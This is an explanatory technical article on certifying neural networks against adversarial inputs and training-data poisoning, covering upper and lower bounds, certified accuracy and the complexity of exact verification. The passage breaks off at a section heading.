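# Sound but incomplete certification: using provable upper bounds when the exact worst case cannot be computed

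## What a certificate guarantees, and what "sound" and "incomplete" mean

A neural network can do well on ordinary data and still fail badly when someone attacks it. An attacker may alter the image the network has to classify, often too slightly for a person to notice, or tamper with the examples used to train it. Researchers can test a network against the attacks they know, but a cleverer attack might still do more harm. A certificate is a mathematical proof that some measure of harm, such as the error rate an attacker can cause, stays within a stated limit for every change of a stated kind.

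The direct way to get such a proof is to compute the worst case and compare it with the limit. For networks of useful size, this usually takes too much computation. Most methods therefore compute an upper bound, a number provably at least as large as the worst case, and compare that with the limit. If the upper bound is within the limit, so is the worst case. But the upper bound may exceed the limit even when the worst case does not, and then the method fails to prove that the network meets the limit.

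### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into one or more numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Certification research usually uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,z)$, which changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums as they are. Most proposed methods assume ReLU networks, according to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). In a classifier, the last layer produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. We write $f(x,\theta)$ for the output on input $x$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and constants.

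Training chooses the weights. It needs a dataset $D$ of examples, each consisting of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$, and a loss function $\ell$ that is large when the network's output disagrees with the label. The training algorithm takes the examples in small groups called batches. For each batch it computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a change of the weights raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short step the opposite way:

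$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(x,\theta^{(t-1)}),\,y\big)$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ denotes the weights after step $t$, $B$ is the batch, $|B|$ is the number of examples in it, and $\alpha$ is the step size. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, and $M(D)$ denotes the final weights. Each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so altering a single example in the first batch can change every later step.

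### Two worst-case questions

Suppose that training is over and the weights no longer change. The attacker can only choose the input. The perturbation model is the exact description of the changes open to the attacker; a common one allows every input whose coordinates each differ from those of a given input $x_0$ by at most some small $\epsilon$. Call that set $\mathcal{B}(x_0)$ and let $J$ measure harm. The input-time question is then how large $J$ can get over the set:

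$$J^\ast = \max_{x\in\mathcal{B}(x_0)} J\big(f(x,\theta)\big)$$

For a classifier, a convenient $J$ is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. If an unaltered photograph of a dog scores 4 for "dog" and the highest score for any other class is 1, $J$ is −3. If $J^\ast$ is −0.5, an attacker can reduce the lead from 3 to 0.5 but cannot change the classification. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) uses this setup and requires the maximum to be strictly below zero, so that a tie does not count as safe.

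The attacker may instead act before training. This is data poisoning: changing the training data in order to damage or steer the network that comes out. The perturbation model is now a set $\mathcal{T}(D)$ of whole datasets. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, describe three such sets. In one, up to $n$ examples may change within fixed limits, which includes the flipping of up to $n$ labels. In another, up to $n$ examples may disappear. The most generous allows someone to swap up to $n$ examples for arbitrary new ones. The training-time question is:

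$$J^\ast = \max_{\tilde D\in\mathcal{T}(D)} J\big(M(\tilde D)\big)$$

$J$ might be the error rate of the finished network on a test set. Under $M$, each candidate dataset $\tilde D$ has its own full training run, final weights and error rate, and the maximum is taken over all candidate datasets. The guarantee depends on what $M$ holds constant, typically the initial weights and the order of the examples. The formula also applies to changes that aren't malicious. For example, if people have the right to withdraw their data, the same maximum, taken over removals, limits how far the withdrawals could change the network's behaviour.

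The weights are known constants in the input-time question, and only the input varies. In the training-time question the weights vary too, and a poisoned example can affect every later prediction.

### The rule, and why it is sound but incomplete

Both questions depend on the largest value a harm can take over a set of allowed changes. This value, $J^\ast$, is the worst-case objective. Let $U$ be a proven upper bound on it, so that $U \ge J^\ast$, and let $b$ be the largest value the user will accept. A bound-based method issues a certificate if $U \le b$.

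The test is sound because $U$ is an upper bound on $J^\ast$. If $U \le b$, then $J^\ast \le U \le b$, so no allowed change can push the harm past $b$. This holds however far $U$ is above $J^\ast$, so a loose bound that passes the test gives as valid a guarantee as a tight one.

The rule is incomplete because it issues no certificate when the property is true but the bound lies above the limit, that is, when $J^\ast \le b < U$. Subtracting $J^\ast$ from both sides of $U \le b$ shows that the rule certifies a true property exactly when the looseness of the bound, $U - J^\ast$, is no greater than the network's margin, $b - J^\ast$, so a network that only just meets its limit needs a nearly exact bound.

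Take a limit of 10% on the error rate that an attacker can cause.

| True worst case $J^\ast$ | Computed bound $U$ | Looseness | Is the property true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9% | 1 point | Yes | Certified |
| 8% | 13% | 5 points | Yes | Not certified |
| 12% | 12% or more | 0 points or more | No | Not certified |

If the true worst case is 8%, it is two points below the 10% limit. A looseness of one point keeps the bound within the limit, but a looseness of five points does not, although the network and the attacker are the same in both rows. If the true worst case is 12%, no sound method can produce a bound of 10% or less, because that figure would be below the true worst case. A program that printed one would contain a mistake. The user sees only $U$, and cannot tell from a bound of 13% whether the true worst case is, say, 8% or 12%.

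Under the general definitions in *No Soundness in the Real World*, a method is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property to be true. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a program that never certifies anything is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. An exact method achieves both, since it computes $J^\ast$ and therefore has $U = J^\ast$.

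Soundness alone can therefore be worth very little. No error rate exceeds 100%, so 100% is a valid $U$ for every network and every attacker. A bound this loose is vacuous, and real methods sometimes produce one. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) compared their exact method with existing incomplete ones, which guaranteed a test accuracy of 0% in every experiment. They attributed this to using smaller datasets than the earlier work.

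### What an attack can show

An attack is one allowed change together with the harm that it causes. The worst case is the maximum over all allowed changes, so the harm from any single one cannot exceed it. Every attack thus supplies a lower bound $L$, and the true worst case lies between the two numbers:

$$L \le J^\ast \le U$$

Finding $L$ for the input-time question means running the network on an altered input. For the training-time question, it means altering the dataset, training a network on it from start to finish, and measuring the result.

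Only $U$ can carry a guarantee. If the best attack so far raises the error rate to 8%, the true worst case may be 8%, or an untried attack may raise it to 12% or 60%. More searching may make a much higher rate less likely, but it cannot prove that no such attack exists. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that sophisticated attackers can break many defences that rested on testing alone again by adapting to them.

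$L$ can refute a claimed limit $b$. For example, an attack that reaches 11% shows that a limit of 10% does not hold, and anyone can check the altered input or dataset. If $U \le b$, the property holds. If $L > b$, it fails. If $L \le b < U$, the bounds do not settle whether it holds. The method in *E-Globe* (2026) closes in on the optimum from both sides and stops as soon as either bound settles the case. If neither does, it continues until the two bounds are within a chosen distance of each other.

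The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues also produces both numbers in a single run. They write the poisoning problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with both continuous and whole-number variables, and pass it to a general solver. Every feasible solution the solver finds is a working attack, which gives an $L$. The solver also maintains a proven bound on all solutions, which is a $U$. If $L$ and $U$ meet, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the current $U$ is still valid, so an exact method that stops early still yields a sound but incomplete certificate.

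### "Not certified" means "unknown"

A missing certificate means either that the network is not robust at that input or that the method is too loose to show that it is, as Li and colleagues explain. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, separate this case from a known violation by giving a tool three possible answers: the property holds, the property is violated, or unknown. For a method that computes only an upper bound, "unknown" is the right answer whenever $U > b$. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) calls this result "inconclusive" and suggests trying again with a more precise analysis.

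Suppose an incomplete method proves 70 out of 100 cases safe and leaves 30 unknown, and a tighter method, run on the same network, proves 75. At least five of the original 30 were safe all along. The 25 cases still unproven may be a mixture of safe and unsafe, and we can't tell the proportions from the counts. A tighter method need not take more time. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) reports that its incomplete method had a higher success rate than the earlier method PRIMA and took 44.6% less time.

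VNN-COMP, an annual competition for tools that check neural networks, penalises wrong answers but not unknowns. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, and nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time. It loses 150 points for an incorrect result, so one false guarantee cancels the points from fifteen correct answers. The organisers usually do not know the correct answer in advance. When two tools disagree, they accept the claim of a violation only if the tool supplies a counterexample that works when they run the network on it.

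After an unknown result, someone who needs a guarantee before using a network still lacks one. But a better bound may be enough to provide it, whereas a network with a known violation needs repair.

### Certified accuracy

Papers in this field mostly report certified accuracy, the share of test points that the network classifies correctly and for which the method has proved that no allowed change alters the classification. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, calls it verified robust accuracy. Both conditions are necessary because a network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly stable but useless as a classifier.

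Higher accuracy is better, whereas higher harm is worse, so the upper and lower bounds switch roles. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, because it counts every point without a proof as an error, including points that are in fact safe. A certified accuracy of 87% is equivalent to an upper bound of 13% on the worst-case error rate. An attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If it succeeds on 30% of the test points, at most 70% can be robust.

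Maleki and Adibi report an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in which the gap is wide. A method that needs little computation certified 14% of the inputs, and a more computationally demanding one, which often failed to finish, certified 22%. Since both methods are sound, a proof from either is enough, and running them in sequence certified 36%. The upper bound on robust accuracy for the same inputs was 48%, so the true figure is between 36% and 48%. Taking the first method's 14% as the robust accuracy would understate it by at least 22 percentage points.

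Poisoned training data adds another source of looseness. The attacker must choose one altered training set, and the network trained on it is tested on every point. A method that examines the test points one at a time allows a different worst training set for each. Suppose one choice of flipped labels makes the network misclassify test point A, another makes it misclassify test point B, and no choice does both. The true worst case is then one error, but the point-by-point count is two. The maximum of a sum is never greater than the sum of the maxima, so the count is sound, but it can be too pessimistic even when the answer for each point is exact.

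Many papers on the input-time question reverse the direction in their formulas in the same way. Li and colleagues, for instance, look for the smallest lead that the right class can have over a wrong one, and they certify the input if that lead stays positive. A sound method must then compute a lower bound on this minimum. This is the same calculation with the signs changed, since their lower bound is $-U$, which is positive exactly when $U$ is negative.

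### How authors use the words

Papers use "verification" and "certification" differently, and some of the differences affect what a claim means. Sosnin and colleagues, in *Abstract Gradient Training*, reserve "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete and use "certification" for those that are sound but incomplete. This distinction is useful, but not all papers follow it. Li and colleagues call both kinds verification, and Maleki and Adibi use the two words interchangeably. The later paper by Sosnin's group uses "exact certification" in its title for a complete method. It is safer to check whether the method is described as "complete" or "exact" than to rely on whether it is called verification or certification.

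The meaning of "sound" also varies. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, a tool is sound if the property holds whenever the tool answers "holds"; a false report of a violation counts against completeness instead. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound tool's counterexamples to be genuine. A tool that prints "violated" whenever $U$ exceeds the limit is therefore sound and incomplete under the survey's definition, but unsound under the 2024 definition if it reports a violation that does not exist. Printing "unknown" instead is compatible with soundness under both definitions.

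In Leino's paper, "complete" has a weaker sense and describes a method together with a class of networks. The method is complete on the class if, for every way of dividing the inputs among the labels that the class can express, at least one network in the class divides them that way and has exactly its robust points certified by the method. The method may not certify exactly the robust points for other networks that divide the inputs in the same way.

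The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can swap meanings, depending on which result counts as positive. Li and colleagues treat a certificate for a robust input as the positive result, so a sound method has no false positives, and its failures to certify are false negatives. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey written from the standpoint of formal verification, treats an alarm as the positive result, so a sound method has no false negatives but may have false positives. Maleki and Adibi describe robust inputs on which a loose method fails as "verified as non-robust", which is misleading because the method has verified nothing about those inputs.

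Some certificates hold only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%, because the method that produces them relies on random sampling.

### The origin in program analysis

The idea of accepting incompleteness to keep soundness is older than the study of attacks on neural networks. It comes from program analysis, which aims to prove that a program can never reach an erroneous state, whatever its inputs. Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* that all non-trivial questions about the possible executions of programs are undecidable, so no algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program. An automatic tool must therefore leave some cases unanswered or get some wrong.

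Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, gives up completeness. The tool analyses a larger set of executions that contains all the real ones and is simpler to describe. If no execution in the larger set reaches an error, no real one does. If some execution in the larger set does reach an error, the tool raises an alarm, which may be false because that execution may be impossible. Testing examines only some of the real executions, so it can miss errors. An attack on a neural network corresponds to a test. The larger set corresponds to a relaxation in optimisation theory, which is an easier problem whose solutions include all those of the original. The maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller than the maximum over the original, and this is how most methods obtain their $U$.

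The choice of the larger set can decide whether a proof succeeds. In *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges*, Cousot asks whether the operation 1/(X+1−Y) is always well defined. Suppose that X and Y are always even, with X between 4 and 26 and Y between 4 and 32. The divisor is then always odd, so it can never be zero. A tool that records only the two ranges has to allow for X = 4 and Y = 5, which would make the divisor zero, so it answers "unknown". A tool that records whether each variable is even or odd can prove the operation safe. Neither tool gives a false assurance, but the first can't complete the proof because it discards the fact that both variables are even.

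In a talk about Astrée, an analyser for control software, Cousot (2007) said that false alarms require extremely costly manual inspection of the code, and that the whole problem is choosing abstractions that raise few or none. His solution was to restrict the family of programs and fit the abstraction to that family.

For neural networks, the obstacle is instead running time. The input-time question for a ReLU network is decidable, meaning that exact methods exist that always return yes or no given enough time. But the problem is NP-complete, and the running time of the known exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

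## Why the exact worst case is usually out of reach

The direct way to find the worst poisoned dataset is to train a model on every possible one. If an attacker flips 5 labels in a two-class training set of 100 examples, there are 75,287,520 ways to choose the five. Each choice gives a different training set, which needs its own training run. At one second per run, the search takes about 2.4 years. For 10 flipped labels among the 60,000 in the MNIST training set, there are about 1.7 × 10^41 choices. MNIST has ten classes, so each flipped label can take nine wrong values, which brings the number of possible training sets to nearly 6 × 10^50.

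If the attacker may change real-valued features instead, there are infinitely many allowed datasets, so they cannot all be listed. Counting only the values a computer can store makes the number finite, but it is still far too large. For example, if each pixel in a 784-pixel image may stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, the image has 3^784 variants, or about 10^374.

Although there are too many candidates to try them all, a faster method may still exist. If each flip raised the harm by a fixed amount, regardless of the other flips, one could sort the 100 amounts and take the five largest without checking all 75 million combinations. Complexity theory studies whether a problem has such a shortcut.

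An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such algorithms can answer. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a proof. A question is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every question in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. "coNP-hard" and "coNP-complete" are defined the same way for coNP. As of early December 2026, nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete question or proved that none exists, so the P versus NP problem was still open. The hardness results below therefore show only that a fast exact algorithm would imply that P = NP, or something similarly unexpected.

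### Finding a harmful input

Suppose the network is fixed and only the input varies. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some allowed input to a ReLU network produces a forbidden output. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about networks. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three variables or negated variables. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

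With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can imitate the logic. "Not x" is $1-x$. The "or" of three values is

$$1-\max\big(0,\;1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\big),$$

which is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. For the "and" of $m$ clauses, the network adds their values, and the sum is $m$ only if every clause is true. A forbidden output of $m$ is then possible exactly when the formula has a solution.

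However, inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. If every variable is ½, so is every negation. Each "or" then receives a total of 3/2 and outputs 1, so every formula appears to have a solution. Katz and colleagues added units meant to exclude such inputs by keeping $\max(0,\epsilon-x)+\max(0,x-1+\epsilon)$ between 0 and $\epsilon$. But at $x=½$ this expression is 0, which is allowed. Sälzer and Lange (2022) noted flaws in the published proofs and repaired them in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, though they saw no reason to doubt the result.

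*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a construction in which inputs between 0 and 1 cannot raise the maximum output. For a variable with input $z$, one pair of ReLU units computes the variable's value as $2(z-½)$, clipped to the range 0 to 1. Another pair computes the value of its negation as $2(½-z)$, clipped the same way. At $z=½$ both values are 0, so an undecided variable makes no clause true. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the output is the number of true clauses, and rounding any other input to 0s and 1s never lowers the output. The largest possible output is therefore $m$, the number of clauses, if the formula has a solution and at most $m-1$ otherwise. If the output is the measure of harm $J$, a polynomial-time method for computing $J^\ast$ exactly on every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

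The problem is no harder than NP because each ReLU unit has only two modes, outputting either zero or its input. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange guess the mode of every unit. The network is then linear, so the search for a harmful input becomes a linear program (an optimisation problem with only linear constraints), which polynomial-time algorithms can solve. The obstacle is the number of combinations of modes, which can reach 2^300, about 2 × 10^90, in a network with 300 ReLU units.

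A certificate must show the opposite, that no harmful input exists, and deciding this is coNP-complete. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved both results for the usual case in robustness research, where an attacker can move a given input by at most a fixed distance. A harmful input is a short proof that the network can fail. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers expect, some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any proof system.

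The problem remains hard even when the shape of the network is restricted. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved coNP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Their result holds for every set of allowed inputs that contains an open region, however simple the set is, so the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer. For deep, narrow networks, *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness with only four units per layer.

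The exact worst case is easier to compute when a shallow network has few inputs. The $k$ units of a single hidden layer divide a space of $d$ inputs into at most about $k^d$ regions, and the network is linear on each. Checking every region is feasible for two inputs but not for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) derives lower bounds on the running time in terms of the number of inputs. It obtains them by translating the search for a clique, a group of mutually connected points in a graph, into a question about a two-layer network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to the size of the clique.

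### Approximating the worst case

Some NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that always come close to the best answer. Such an algorithm would be very useful for certification, because a nearly exact bound is enough unless the network only just meets its limit. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, studied this for the smallest harmful perturbation, the least change to an input that alters the classification. They measured a change by adding up the absolute changes to all coordinates, the $\ell_1$ distance. Let $r_0$ be the size of the smallest harmful perturbation, and let $r \le r_0$ be the distance up to which a method can prove the network safe. Their theorem is that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio $r_0/r$ of at most

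$$(1-o(1))\ln n$$

for every network with $n$ neurons, unless P = NP. The term $o(1)$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The abstract gives the factor as $0.99\ln n$. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9.2, but the theorem describes growth and does not fix the factor for any particular size.

The proof uses the set-cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain all $n$ elements. Each input of the network stands for a set, and each of $n$ hidden units stands for an element. A hidden unit switches on if the attacker has switched on at least one input whose set contains its element, and the classification changes only when all $n$ units are on. The attacker starts from an input of all zeros, so the smallest perturbation that changes the classification switches on the inputs for the smallest cover. Other researchers had proved that the size of the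 smallest cover is hard to approximate. The version of the proof for real-valued inputs adds at least one unit for every set, so the number of units exceeds $n$. This can lower the constant in front of the logarithm, but the approximation factor still grows logarithmically.

The worst-case objective $J^\ast$ is also hard to approximate. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, builds a network with one hidden layer from a 3-SAT formula with $m$ clauses. Its largest output is exactly

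$$J^\ast = \frac{m-u}{3},$$

where $u$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. By a theorem of Håstad, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that have a solution from formulas in which every assignment makes at most 90% of the clauses true. $J^\ast$ is $m/3$ for a formula of the former kind and at most $0.3m$ for one of the latter kind. Suppose that a polynomial-time method always produced an upper bound no more than 10% above $J^\ast$. Its bound would be at least $m/3$ if the formula had a solution and at most $0.33m$ if no assignment satisfied more than 90% of the clauses, so the method would tell them apart. Unless P = NP, every fast sound method must therefore exceed the true worst case by more than 10% on some networks.

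### Choosing weights

The results so far take the weights as given. Marro and Lombardi also consider someone who wants to choose the weights so that no attack on a given input succeeds. The question has two layers:

$$\exists\,\theta\in\Theta\;\;\forall\,x'\in\mathcal{B}(x_0):\quad f(x',\theta)\text{ and }f(x_0,\theta)\text{ give the same class}$$

The problem is to decide whether some choice of permitted weights keeps the classification the same under every attack. This differs from finding a harmful input, which requires only one successful choice, because the chosen weights must also withstand every possible attack. Checking that condition is already coNP-complete.

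Marro and Lombardi proved that this question is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^P$. A question belongs to this class if its "yes" answers have short proofs that one could check in polynomial time if NP questions took a single step to answer. Most researchers expect the class to be larger than NP. Their proof starts from a formula with two groups of variables. The weights encode the values of one group, the input encodes the values of the other, and the classification changes if the formula becomes true. Weights are then robust if no values for the input's group make the formula true.

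The theorem holds even for a single input, but it depends on the set $\Theta$ of permitted weights. If all weights were permitted, setting them to zero would give a constant output that no attack could change. The problem concerns only whether $\Theta$ contains robust weights, and involves no training data or training algorithm.

Some questions about poisoned models have the same two-layer form. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that makes a network assign the attacker's chosen class to any input carrying a certain pattern, called a trigger. A network has a backdoor if some trigger works for all inputs. Wurm proved that deciding whether such a trigger exists is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete if its pixels take values from a finite list. So a backdoor detector that makes only polynomially many calls to an exact robustness checker cannot be exact on all networks, unless $\Sigma_2^P$ is no larger than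 a class that most researchers think is smaller.

Training in its ideal form also requires deciding whether any weights fit the data to within a given error. In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) proved that this problem is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. ∃ℝ contains NP, and most researchers expect it to be strictly larger. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow had proved the same in 2021 for networks with specially designed connections, but their examples become easy to train if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The 2022 result holds for fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs, and some of the examples in its proof cannot be fitted perfectly with rational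 weights. With only one output, the problem is in NP.

Practical training avoids this difficulty because it does not require the best possible weights. Gradient descent runs for a set number of steps and usually produces good weights, but without any guarantee that they are optimal.

### Certifying one fixed training run

A poisoning certificate covers the weights that the training algorithm actually produces, even if better ones exist. When the initial weights and the order of the examples are fixed, each dataset leads to exactly one set of final weights, so $J^\ast$ is a single maximisation over the allowed datasets.

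| Question | What a "yes" requires | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can an allowed input make this network fail? | An input | NP-complete |
| Can permitted weights withstand every attack? | Weights that work against all inputs | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Can any weights fit the data this well? | Real-valued weights | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Can an allowed dataset make this training run end badly? | A dataset | NP-complete, by the argument below |

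*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) defines a certificate for the problem in the last row, where the training algorithm and initial weights are given. It also states, citing earlier work, that computing tight bounds on the final model is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard. Marro and Lombardi's theorem does not show this, because in their problem someone may choose any permitted weights, whereas here the dataset determines them.

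The problem is very unlikely to be $\Sigma_2^P$-hard. Suppose that the training run takes polynomially many steps and stores its numbers with a limited number of digits, as real computers do. A poisoned dataset is then enough to prove that the harm can exceed a limit, because anyone can check it by repeating the training run and measuring the harm. Deciding whether the harm can exceed the limit is therefore in NP, and deciding whether a certificate exists is in coNP. This remains true if the attacker may alter both the training data and the test inputs, since the proof can include both.

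The problem is still hard even for a model with no hidden layers and a single training step. Take a 3-SAT formula with $k$ variables and a linear model with score $w_0x_0+w_1x_1+\dots+w_kx_k$. Initially $w_0=1$ and all other weights are 0. For each variable $i$, there is one training example with $x_i=1$, zeros elsewhere and the label 0, which the attacker may flip to 1. The loss is half the squared difference between score and label. A single step on the whole batch with step size $k$ then sets each other weight $w_i$ to the label $y_i$ and leaves $w_0$ at 1, so the attacker's choice of which labels to flip assigns true or false to every variable.

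The test set has one point per clause. For "a or b or not c", the point has 1 in the positions of a and b, −1 in the position of c, and ½ in position 0. Its score is

$$w_a+w_b-w_c+\tfrac12,$$

which equals the number of true parts of the clause minus ½. For clauses with more or fewer negations, only the entry in position 0 changes. If the model predicts class 1 for positive scores and the correct class is always 0, it misclassifies a test point exactly when the corresponding clause is true. The attacker can therefore cause an error rate of 100% if and only if the formula has a solution.

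Certifying a limit on the error rate is thus coNP-hard for label flipping and a single step of gradient descent. By Håstad's theorem, it is NP-hard even to distinguish cases where the attacker can reach 100% error from those where the attacker can reach at most 90%. Each test point is easy to analyse alone, since suitable flips can make any single clause true. The problem is hard because one set of flips must work for all the points at once. Adding up the separate worst cases would give 100% error for every formula.

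*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a single test point. The attacker flips training labels so that some linear classifier fits all the new labels and also assigns the attacker's chosen class to the test point. Deciding whether the smallest number of flips needed is below a given threshold is NP-complete. In one collection of handwritten digits with thousands of training examples, two flips were enough to get a particular 0 classified as a 4. But the paper treats the training procedure as unknown, so the attack succeeds if any classifier that fits the labels misclassifies the test point, even though a fixed training run produces only one classifier and might not produce one that does.

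### Why training adds products of unknowns

Certifying a training run is also harder in a way that NP-completeness does not capture. In a trained network, each unit multiplies unknown values from the previous layer by known weights, so the result is linear in the unknowns. ReLU adds only a choice between two linear cases. Exact solvers rely on this structure when they succeed on small instances.

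During training on poisoned data, the weights become unknown as well. After the first update they depend on the attacker's changes, so the next pass through the network multiplies unknown weights by unknown activations. Computing the gradient adds more products. For a weight $w$ that multiplies an activation $a$ to produce $z = wa$, the derivatives of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=a\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z},\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}=w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z},$$

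and every factor on the right may be unknown. The update subtracts a multiple of $\partial\ell/\partial w$ from $w$, and the next step multiplies the result again.

A model with two weights shows how quickly these products build up. Let the output be $vw$ for an input of 1, let the loss be $½(vw-y)^2$, and suppose that the attacker can choose the label $y$ from an interval. Each step computes

$$v'=v-\alpha(vw-y)w,\qquad w'=w-\alpha(vw-y)v.$$

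If the initial weights are nonzero numbers, both weights are linear in $y$ after one step. The second step contains the product $vw^2$, so the weights then have degree 3, and each further step triples the degree. After ten steps the weights are polynomials of degree 19,683 in a single unknown label, even though the model has no ReLU units. Lorenz and colleagues note that one could in principle write an entire training run as one exact optimisation problem, but they call this computationally infeasible.

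Wurm isolates the effect of the products by studying networks whose units only add and multiply by weights, with no ReLU. If the weights are known, the usual verification questions are linear programs, which are in P. If each weight can instead take any real value in a small interval, deciding whether some choice of weights leads to a forbidden output is ∃ℝ-complete. The problem stays this hard even if the width of the intervals shrinks as a fixed power of the number of weights. For ReLU networks, proving that all such weights are safe is correspondingly hard. Unless NP = ∃ℝ, no polynomial-size translation can turn the problem into the mixed-integer linear programs that solvers use for fixed weights.

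Some methods first compute an interval for each final weight and then check the network for all weights in those intervals. This check can be hard to do exactly even if the intervals are perfect. The proof of this hardness requires some weights to appear in two places in the network, as in convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many positions of an image. The complexity is unknown if every weight appears only once and has its own interval.

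### Worst-case hardness and typical networks

All of these proofs use specially built examples. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise in practice. A network trained on photographs is not designed to encode a difficult logical formula, and it may be much easier to analyse. Despite their theorem about the worst case, Weng and colleagues developed fast lower bounds that came within a factor of two to three of the exact smallest perturbation on small networks.

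Computing the exact worst case probably remains hard even when a little random noise destroys any exact coincidences between weights. Soltanalian studied networks that an adversary picks and random noise then alters, changing every weight and constant independently. The noise has a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, while the original values lie between −1 and 1. If an exact method ran in polynomial time on average over the noise, for every starting network, then randomised algorithms could solve all NP problems in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which most researchers consider nearly as unlikely as P = NP. The proof works because the gap between the safe and the unsafe networks grows in proportion to the number of clauses $m$, and at this noise level it outgrows the total effect of the noise. The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$.

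This shows that hard cases are not always fragile, but the adversary still picks the starting network. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and none of the other theorems settles that either. They show that, under the usual assumptions, no method can be both fast and exact on every network. A method can still be fast and exact if it accepts only certain networks or attacks.

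*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) studies networks whose activations take only two values. If the attacker covers part of an image with a uniform colour, the output changes only at certain values of that colour and is constant in between. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore check robustness to this attack exactly.

The exact worst case can sometimes be computed for poisoning too. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) says exact certificates were previously lacking because it is difficult to capture how a change in the data affects training. Its method, LabelCert, avoids following the training steps by considering infinitely wide networks, for which training gives the same result as a simpler model called a support vector machine. The remaining optimisation problem is NP-hard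 in the worst case, and LabelCert is practical only for a few hundred training examples, according to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026).

Mohgaonkar and colleagues reduced the computation to polynomial time under certain conditions, which made exact certificates possible on common image datasets. They also cover infinitely wide networks trained with a regression loss, which are equivalent to kernel regression, so the score of a test point is a weighted sum of the training labels. With two classes, the effects of separate label flips add up, so sorting them is enough to find the worst set of flips for that point. The certificates are exact for the infinitely wide network and one test point at a time, but not for a network of ordinary width or the error rate on a whole test set.

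## Computing the exact worst case on small problems

When a problem lacks such special structure, an exact method has to search through cases. The search is worth trying if quick calculations can rule out most of the cases in advance. This tends to be possible for trained networks in which few ReLU units can change mode, and for short training runs of simple models with few poisoned examples.

### Encoding a trained network

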